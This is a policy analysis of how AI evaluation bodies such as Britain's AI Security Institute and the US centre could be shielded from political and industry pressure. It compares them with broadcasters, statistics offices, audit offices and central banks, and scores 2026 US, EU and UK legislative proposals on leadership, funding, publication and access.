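The comparison is weakest on audience and purpose. A broadcaster serves millions of citizens, while an AI evaluation body's most important reader may be the Prime Minister, and a body that keeps its distance from ministers may lose their attention. The broadcasters' rules suit an evaluator's findings well, but accident investigators, statistics offices, audit offices and central banks are better models for the advice it gives ministers.

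### A smaller audience

When politicians threatened public broadcasters in Lithuania and the Czech Republic, well over 100,000 people in each country signed a petition or joined a rally. When the White House reportedly stopped the US centre from publishing assessments, the public objections came mainly from a few members of Congress. Viewers can also judge a broadcaster for themselves. Poles, for example, could compare TVP's news with that of a private channel, TVN. Almost nobody can repeat a test on an unreleased model, so outsiders can't tell whether a favourable report is accurate or lenient.

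Safeguards that rely on public anger will therefore protect an evaluator less well. Australian ministers bypassed the ABC's nomination panel despite the embarrassment, even though most Australians know the ABC. An evaluator needs rules that work even if nobody protests. For example, its reports could be published unless a minister signs an order to block them, or its budget could continue unless MPs vote it down.

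A small audience can still be powerful. CEPA reports that governments, industry and researchers depend on AISI's evaluations, and the White House dropped its request to withhold models from AISI after 17 days, even though there had been no public protest. The wider audience may also be growing. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

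### Permission and secrets

Reporters can gather most news without permission, but evaluators need access to models that AI companies own. Open-weight models offer a partial substitute. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, closed models released at the same time as these two could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.6 times as long. An evaluator without company access could still do useful work, but its findings would be out of date and it would learn nothing about the safeguards on unreleased closed models.

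Much evaluation work also involves state secrets, and the government decides who gets security clearance. From the 1930s until the 1980s MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, secretly vetted BBC staff and applicants, and the public found out only when the Observer exposed the practice in 1985. An AI evaluation body has a much better reason to vet people, because its testers handle models that could help someone build a weapon. But officials could use clearance to keep out critics just as secretly, so the right to have a judge review a refusal should cover testers as well as the director.

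Secrecy is also one reason for the state to do this testing. CEPA points out that national institutes have security information that AI companies lack.

### Advising the Prime Minister

Nobody expects the BBC to advise the government, but AISI has had that job from the start. AISI's founding paper, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called understanding AI's risks a "first step" that would then inform government action. Herbie Bradley, who helped set AISI up, told CEPA that its success came from "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". A body that stayed well away from politicians might have had more formal freedom but much less political support, funding and talent. The US centre had tested Anthropic's models but had little influence on the June decision to take them offline.

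Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to the Cabinet Office, the adviser's work covered economic growth as well as national security, and the AI minister credited Leung with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. One of the people in charge of AISI's technical work was therefore also helping the government attract AI investment, which shows the drawback of an evaluation body being so close to government.

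There is no evidence that this softened a test, and AISI continued to find flaws in leading models. But an adviser to the Prime Minister has a duty to consider whether a finding would hurt the government, which an independent tester must not do. One person would find it hard to do both jobs, and even harder to convince outsiders that they could.

Leung left both posts because of personal circumstances, and the government announced no rule against combining them. Her current roles, as AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser, are less troubling together because security advice depends directly on test results. The government plans to appoint a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister, and that adviser should not have a job at AISI.

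Scientists can still advise ministers when the two jobs are kept separate. In April 2020 it emerged that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief political adviser, had attended meetings of SAGE, the scientific group advising on the pandemic. Downing Street denied that he had influenced the group's advice, but SAGE's minutes were secret, so outsiders couldn't check. The government began publishing the minutes about a month later, which let the public read the scientists' advice while SAGE continued to advise ministers.

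### The directors' letter of November 2026

AISI came closer to that kind of openness with *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which its two directors wrote on 29 November. The next day, Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. His office published the four-page letter that afternoon.

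The directors told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Their main conclusion, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), was that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors said they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

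Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February, newer models had cut the doubling time to less than five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Over a year, task length grows nearly threefold if it doubles every eight months and more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

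The directors candidly gave the Prime Minister bad news and told him how unsure they were. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) notes in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* that Burnham's government had until then followed a looser AI policy than the rest of Europe, so the letter implied that this policy might need to change.

But the letter was also easy for Burnham to publish. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he used the same hearing to call for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the Budget had put another £500 million into work that included testing advanced models. The letter supported all of this. The passages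 he read out did not criticise any minister or name any company.

De Zoete and Burnikell might have written the same letter to a Prime Minister who didn't want to hear it. A better test of their candour would be a warning that the government's own plan wouldn't work, or that a company about to invest in Britain had weak safeguards. Burnham also decided whether to publish this letter, and nobody outside government knows whether the directors have sent others that he kept private.

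One clear benefit of publication was that others could check Burnham's remarks against the directors' own words. After reading the passage on whether AI could build better AI without human involvement, Burnham added that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters story, attributed those words to AISI, but Byrne's transcript gives them as Burnham's own comment. The directors had called the matter "highly uncertain". If they had briefed him privately, their caution would have been lost in the retelling and nobody could have corrected the account.

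### Do protected experts threaten democracy?

Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He was arguing for controls on AI, but the same principle counts against giving an evaluator too much protection. A director whom neither voters nor ministers could remove might choose the most alarming tests to slow down an industry that voters want to grow.

The worry is reasonable because AISI already does more than test. It describes one of its aims as helping "to shape global policymaking", and Burnham's office says it will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help build a British AI auditing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would take a deliberate political decision. Helping to build the industry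 would also give AISI an interest in the success of firms whose work it ought to judge.

An evaluator's independence should cover its findings but not its policy preferences. Suppose testers find that a model raises the share of novices who complete a difficult laboratory step from 10% to 15%. Ministers should have no say over those numbers or over how confident the testers are in them. But testers have no special authority to decide whether the increase justifies keeping the model off the market, which depends on what the public would lose without it.

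| Question | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Which dangers matter most to the country? | Parliament and ministers |
| Which models and tests would reveal them? | The evaluator |
| How large is the effect, and how certain is it? | The evaluator |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Parliament and ministers |
| Should a company delay or withdraw a model? | Ministers or a regulator, with published reasons |

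The line between findings and policy isn't always this clear. If testers choose the score at which they call a model "dangerous", they make part of the policy decision themselves. Ministers could deal with this by publishing, before any test, the level of risk at which they would act. A government could also call an awkward finding "policy" and tell the evaluator to stay out of it, so the evaluator should decide what counts as a finding.

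In the passages Burnham read out, the directors made a forecast and left him to decide what to do about it. The government has been less careful to separate the evaluators' role from its own. Its factsheet on AISI's trends report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), describes the work as "government-led testing" and the government as the report's publisher. In 2025 Kyle, then the minister responsible for AISI, promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about its work. MPs need to hear about findings directly, because some will embarrass the minister who would otherwise pass them on.

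### Accident investigators: a duty to reply

America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them. By law, the Transportation Secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. A similar rule would help an AI evaluator keep its distance from ministers without losing influence, because they would have to answer it even if its office weren't near theirs.

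The board says more than 80% of its recommendations have been adopted, but this doesn't show that the duty to reply is the reason, because the board may avoid recommending things that nobody will do. Recipients can also reply by refusing. The board began calling for technology to stop trains automatically around 1970, and Congress required it only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people. AI companies should also have to reply, but 90 days is too long when a model is already on sale, and two weeks would be more sensible.

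### Statistics offices: dates that ministers can't move

National statistics offices announce in advance when they will publish, so a minister can't hold back bad figures until after an election. Since July 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics has also refused to show ministers its figures early. Some ministers had previously seen them up to 24 hours before release. The economists Alexander Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe found that shortly before British figures came out, the pound had tended to move in the direction the figures would then push it, which suggests leaks. They also found that this stopped after ministers lost early access.

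A fixed publication date protects statistics better than it protects the people who produce them. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published weak employment figures. AI companies don't release models on a fixed calendar, but the publication deadline suggested for AISI would give much the same protection. Security officials who read a report in advance shouldn't show it to ministers or their political advisers.

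### Audit offices: a legal limit on policy opinions

The law bars Britain's National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives. This restriction also protects the auditors, because ministers find it harder to accuse them of playing politics.

The limit hasn't made the office timid. In March 2024 it reported that the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda would cost at least £370 million, after the Home Office declined to give the full figure. The auditors didn't comment on whether the plan was right, but the figure was still very damaging. One case can't prove that the rule works in general, but an AI evaluator would need to do much the same with a dangerous model that ministers like.

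### Central banks: a letter that the government can't prevent

The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and since 1997 the Bank has chosen the interest rate needed to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and saying what the Bank will do about it. Governors have written many of these letters, including several during the high inflation of 2022 and 2023.

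There is better evidence for the whole arrangement than for the letters alone. Investors' long-term expectations of inflation, as measured by bond prices, fell by roughly half a percentage point after the government announced the Bank's independence. This suggests investors believed the Bank would resist political pressure, but it doesn't show how much the letters contributed.

Central banks are a poor model for AI evaluators in one important respect, because they make policy as well as measure its results. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should give unelected officials the power to make policy only when legislatures can set a clear goal and check whether the officials meet it. Nobody can yet define "safe AI" as precisely as 2% inflation, so an evaluator shouldn't decide which models a company may sell.

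The open letter is still worth copying. An act could require AISI's directors to write publicly to the Prime Minister whenever a measured ability passes an agreed level or starts doubling much faster than before. A letter like the one of 29 November would then be published whether or not it suited Downing Street. Choosing the trigger would be difficult because good testers can disagree about what a model can do, whereas Britain has one official inflation figure. So the directors should also be free to send a public letter on their own judgement, as long as they explain which measurements worried them.

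## Would current proposals have withstood the pressures of 2026?

Current proposals would mostly not have withstood the pressures of 2026. The proposals in Congress would give AI evaluators more money and, in some cases, much more power over companies, but they seem to offer little protection from the White House. Two House drafts spell out the US centre's duties, but neither would have kept its chosen director in the job or kept its reports and testing agreements public. The EU already has strong access rules for its own evaluators, and Britain has no bill to assess.

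### Two drafts for the US centre

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is modest. Its 16 June text would write the US centre's duties into law for the first time and keep the centre inside NIST. The president could no longer close it by announcement, although the law would expire after five years. The centre would also be renamed again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

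Little else would change. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to. Companies would still decide whether to share their models, and anything they shared would stay secret unless they agreed to release it. No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This limit would encourage companies to cooperate, but it might stop a regulator from acting on a danger that the centre had found with a company's help.

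The act would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's regular funding for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, wanted a higher figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that a procedural rule blocked amendments above $20 million. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action.

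The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had gone much further. This discussion draft, dated 2 June, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and would authorise $100 million a year for three years. The centre could also charge fees to auditors and large AI developers, keep the money in its own Treasury account and spend it without another vote in Congress.

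The draft would also make large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, undergo audits by private "independent verification organisations":

1. An organisation applies to the centre's director for a licence. It must describe its methods, disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Each large developer hires a licensed auditor within a year of the act's passage and undergoes an audit every six months after that.
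3. The developer gives the auditor unredacted records and access to its systems and staff. It can impose narrow security rules, but the auditor must report any material limit on its access.
4. The auditor sends the director a signed report. If it later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report that.
5. The director must revoke the licence if the auditor loses its independence, or if models it verified turn out not to have kept catastrophic risk acceptably low.

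The last step gives the director power over every auditor, and nothing in the draft stops the White House from dismissing the director. An administration that wanted gentler audits of a favoured company could therefore put pressure on auditors through the director. The draft also defines an acceptable risk as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh. Auditors would have to make a largely political judgement, which would give politicians more reason to care who the auditors were.

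One provision would make audit findings harder to suppress. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the audit reports and could sue companies that broke the rules. Most of these attorneys general are elected, and a president can't dismiss them.

Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced the draft. Transformer reports that it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because its clause overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats.

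### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

On 23 July the two representatives introduced the draft's oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September. That version would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

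Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models or have them tested, and all three would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government decides:

- **FRONTIER** relies on private auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards.
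- **MONITOR**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, also relies on private auditors but requires approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE**, a discussion draft whose outline appeared in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the companies used them even internally.

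Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, a long wait at the current pace of AI development.

Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*) thought a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was far from a deal. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call (2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

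Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which should help Trahan and Schiff. But President Trump would still have to sign any bill that limited his power over the centre, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

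### Britain and the EU

A parliamentary committee has called for an AI bill, but ministers have not published one and have so far responded more narrowly. In October, the AI minister promised to amend a cybersecurity bill already under way to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Meanwhile, Burnham has concentrated on his proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

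Incident reports could give AISI useful evidence if companies had to share them with it. The October plans would not give AISI its own statute, protection for its leaders or a right to test models. By then, AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The EU's AI Act goes further on access. When the AI Office evaluates a model, the Commission can request access through software interfaces and even the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The experts must declare their interests publicly and may not take instructions from anyone.

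These are good rules for the experts, but the Commission chooses them for renewable two-year terms, so an expert who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy it. The Commission also decides whether to act on an alert, and Article 92 doesn't require it to publish an evaluation's findings. The article lets the Commission investigate suspected problems but doesn't give it a routine right to test every model before release.

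### A self-regulator for AI?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private non-profit that regulates American brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees fund it. Its board hires the chief executive and must have more members from outside the industry than from inside. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and reviews its penalties.

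A body built this way would have protected its director much better than the US centre could in April, because no president or minister would do the hiring. It would be weaker against pressure from the industry. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending almost any of them. An AI version might have eight large members, and if one paid a quarter of the budget, its threat to move its models or lawyers elsewhere would be serious.

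FINRA's power also depends on the government agency above it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. An AI self-regulator that tried to block a model would probably face the same objection, and officials whom the president can influence would make the final decision.

### Scoring the proposals

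The table gives a "yes" for the following safeguards:

- **Leaders:** limits on who can appoint or dismiss them
- **Legal basis:** duties set by law
- **Money:** income that doesn't depend on a yearly decision
- **Publication:** a duty to publish findings about named models
- **Access:** a legal duty on companies to let evaluators in

"Reported" means that Hashim and colleagues describe the safeguard, and a dash means that their comparison doesn't cover the point.

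| Proposal | Leaders | Legal basis | Money | Publication | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No | Yes, for five years | No | No | No |
| Draft Great American AI Act | No | Yes, for three years | Partly, through fees | Partly, combined audit findings only | Yes, for licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | – | Reported | – | – | Reported, for private auditors |
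| MONITOR Act | – | Reported | – | – | Reported, for private auditors |
| SAFE AI Act | – | Reported | – | – | Reported, for government evaluators |
| EU AI Act | Partly, for the scientific panel | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| British AI bill | No text | No text | No text | No text | No text |
| Hassabis's standards body | No text | No text | No text | No text | No text |

Legislators have paid most attention to access and legal status. Both matter, but neither would have helped Collin Burns, the director removed in April, very much. The draft Great American AI Act has the best American funding rules, but they would expire after three years, along with the rest of the centre's legal basis. Whoever held power then could let the protections lapse by doing nothing, as British ministers can with the BBC's Charter.

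### Five events of 2026

The next table asks what would have happened if a suitable safeguard had been in force.

| Event | Suitable safeguard | Likely effect | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director removed, April | An outside board that appoints the director; dismissal only for cause | Delayed, or prevented if the centre were outside the executive branch | Neither House draft |
| Testing agreements removed from public view, May | A duty to keep their terms public | Prevented | Neither House draft |
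| Publication stopped, June | A duty to publish unless an official signs an order | Prevented an informal pause; made a formal one visible | Neither House draft for named models; the Great American AI Act for combined findings |
| New models withheld from AISI, September | A legal duty on companies to give access | Delayed at most | EU AI Act, but only for the EU's evaluators |
| Informal reporting to the White House, autumn | A public record of contacts | Made visible | Neither House draft |

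The May problem is the easiest to fix. Congress could require the centre to publish its agreements with companies, except for passages that would reveal security details. The AI Security and Innovation Act requires the director to set up a process for such agreements, but not to publish them.

If the draft Great American AI Act had been in force in June, the White House could still have stopped the centre from publishing its own tests. The centre would have had to keep summarising auditors' findings across companies, though its director would have chosen the timing and redactions. State attorneys general would also have had the individual audit reports, though they might not have been free to publish them. The White House could therefore no longer have kept a dangerous finding to itself.

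Both drafts would have made the autumn's contacts with the White House look more normal. They let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, and require other officials to include the director in White House discussions of AI policy. This could give the centre more influence than it had over the June export controls. But neither draft requires a record of what the White House asks for in return. A published log of each meeting's date, participants and subject would be enough to show whether a meeting came just before a change in the centre's work.

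An American law could have helped AISI in September by barring federal officials from asking companies to withhold models from allied governments' testers. Neither House draft does this. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the US centre share information with similar institutes abroad, but a director the White House can dismiss is unlikely to share what the White House has just asked companies to withhold.

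### Would a new home help the US centre?

Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, according to Transformer. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth conflicts with warning people about a profitable product.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

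The Energy Department has supercomputers and experts on nuclear weapons, and its way of employing scientists offers some protection. Universities and companies run 16 of its 17 national laboratories under contract and employ their staff, so a purge of federal employees doesn't reach the laboratories' scientists directly. In February 2025, when the centre's probationary staff feared for their jobs, the department dismissed hundreds of federal employees at its nuclear weapons agency, then hurriedly took most of them back.

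But much of the laboratories' weapons work is secret, and a centre there might publish even less. The Energy Department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would have its own conflict of interest. The president can dismiss the energy secretary as well as the commerce secretary, and the White House could have removed Burns from either department.

Spreading appointments among several departments has the same weakness. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) published by Senator Mark Warner's office would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST, with members chosen by NIST's director, the Commerce Secretary, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and others. This resembles the divided appointments that protect some broadcasters, except that those officials all work for the same president.

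The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The director would have one fewer boss, and the head of NIST would no longer be the obvious person to fill in when the director's post was vacant. But the centre would lose some of NIST's reputation for neutral measurement and be closer to a cabinet member. The AI Security and Innovation Act only allows the Commerce Secretary to study moving the centre, and only to another place within the department.

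Moving the centre seems worth the disruption only if it puts the centre outside the president's control, for example in an agency that works for Congress. Otherwise Congress would do better to work on rules for dismissal and publication, which would help the centre wherever it was.

### Does compulsory access make evaluators stronger?

A legal duty to give evaluators access would remove AI companies' easiest way to punish an evaluator, which is to deny it access next time. It would also end the advantage that agreeable evaluators have over demanding ones.

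Under the draft Great American AI Act, a company that refused its auditor access could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Over a year that comes to $365 million, or about 1.2% of revenue for a company earning $30 billion. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its turnover, or $900 million. A company might accept either fine to protect a secret it thought was worth more, so the American draft sensibly also lets the attorney general ask a court to order compliance.

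The case against compulsory access is that companies don't need to influence an evaluator they can ignore, but if it can enter their buildings, they will want a say in who leads it and how much money it gets. That is probably right about companies. It is less convincing about governments, because the White House repeatedly interfered with the US centre in 2026 even though the centre had no power over anyone.

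The power to block a model's release threatens an evaluator's independence more than the right to test the model does. Under MONITOR, a company would need approval before a release that might be worth billions. A president who disliked the company could delay approval and would want a test result that justified the delay, while a president who liked the company would want a result that supported approval. Either would put pressure on the testers, even if someone else made the final decision.

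Congress could reduce this pressure by keeping the testers separate from the officials who decide, and by publishing the test results before the decision. The draft Great American AI Act partly does this by giving private auditors the right of access. The president doesn't appoint the auditors' leaders, so this also avoids some of the problems that the Supreme Court's June ruling causes for federal bodies with powers over companies. But the president could still put pressure on the auditors through the director who licenses them. An auditor facing the loss of its licence should therefore get a hearing before an independent panel and keep working until the panel decides, unless it has leaked secrets or faked results. The draft already allows for expert panels, but only to advise the director.

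### What private auditors need

Private auditors need more protection than public evaluators, mostly because they have clients. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group ARI (2026) and its allies argued that audits must be mandatory and independent. Making audits mandatory is easier than making them independent, because a company that must hire an auditor will still prefer a lenient one.

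Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Critics such as Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, consider the bill as a whole much weaker than FRONTIER. The draft's payment rule helps but doesn't go far enough, because an auditor on a flat fee can still lose next year's contract. If companies keep choosing their auditors, each appointment should last about three years. The company should need the regulator's consent to end it early and should have to change auditors when it expires.

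Private auditors also need a rule about who can own them because, unlike AISI, they can be bought. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire. The draft Great American AI Act would require the director to revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence from the industry, which would presumably cover a sale to an AI company. The Act should also cover serious talks about a sale, because they could influence an audit months before any deal.

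Lawsuits are another difference. An auditor with a few dozen staff couldn't survive a claim over a disaster that killed thousands of people, and without some protection few organisations would take the work. But the draft protects auditors too much. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only over death or serious injury, and only if they proved wilful misconduct. Someone who lost a business because an auditor knowingly approved a dangerous model could not sue. Capping damages, except for deliberate falsehood, would keep auditors in business and still give them a reason to be careful.

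Auditors would need security clearances to learn what intelligence agencies know about attackers, which a government evaluator can find out more easily. They would also need to be more open than most private organisations, which aren't normally subject to freedom of information laws or state audits. The draft requires auditors to disclose their funding to the director but lets them check their own staff for conflicts of interest. PBS's experience with *Pension Peril* suggests that someone else should check for those conflicts.

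The audits wouldn't need many people. If six people spent four months on each audit, auditing eight large developers twice a year would take about 32 full-time assessors. Finding 32 who are both skilled and independent of the industry would be harder.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. No federal law yet defines who qualifies as an auditor, so companies may have to choose theirs before Congress settles the question.
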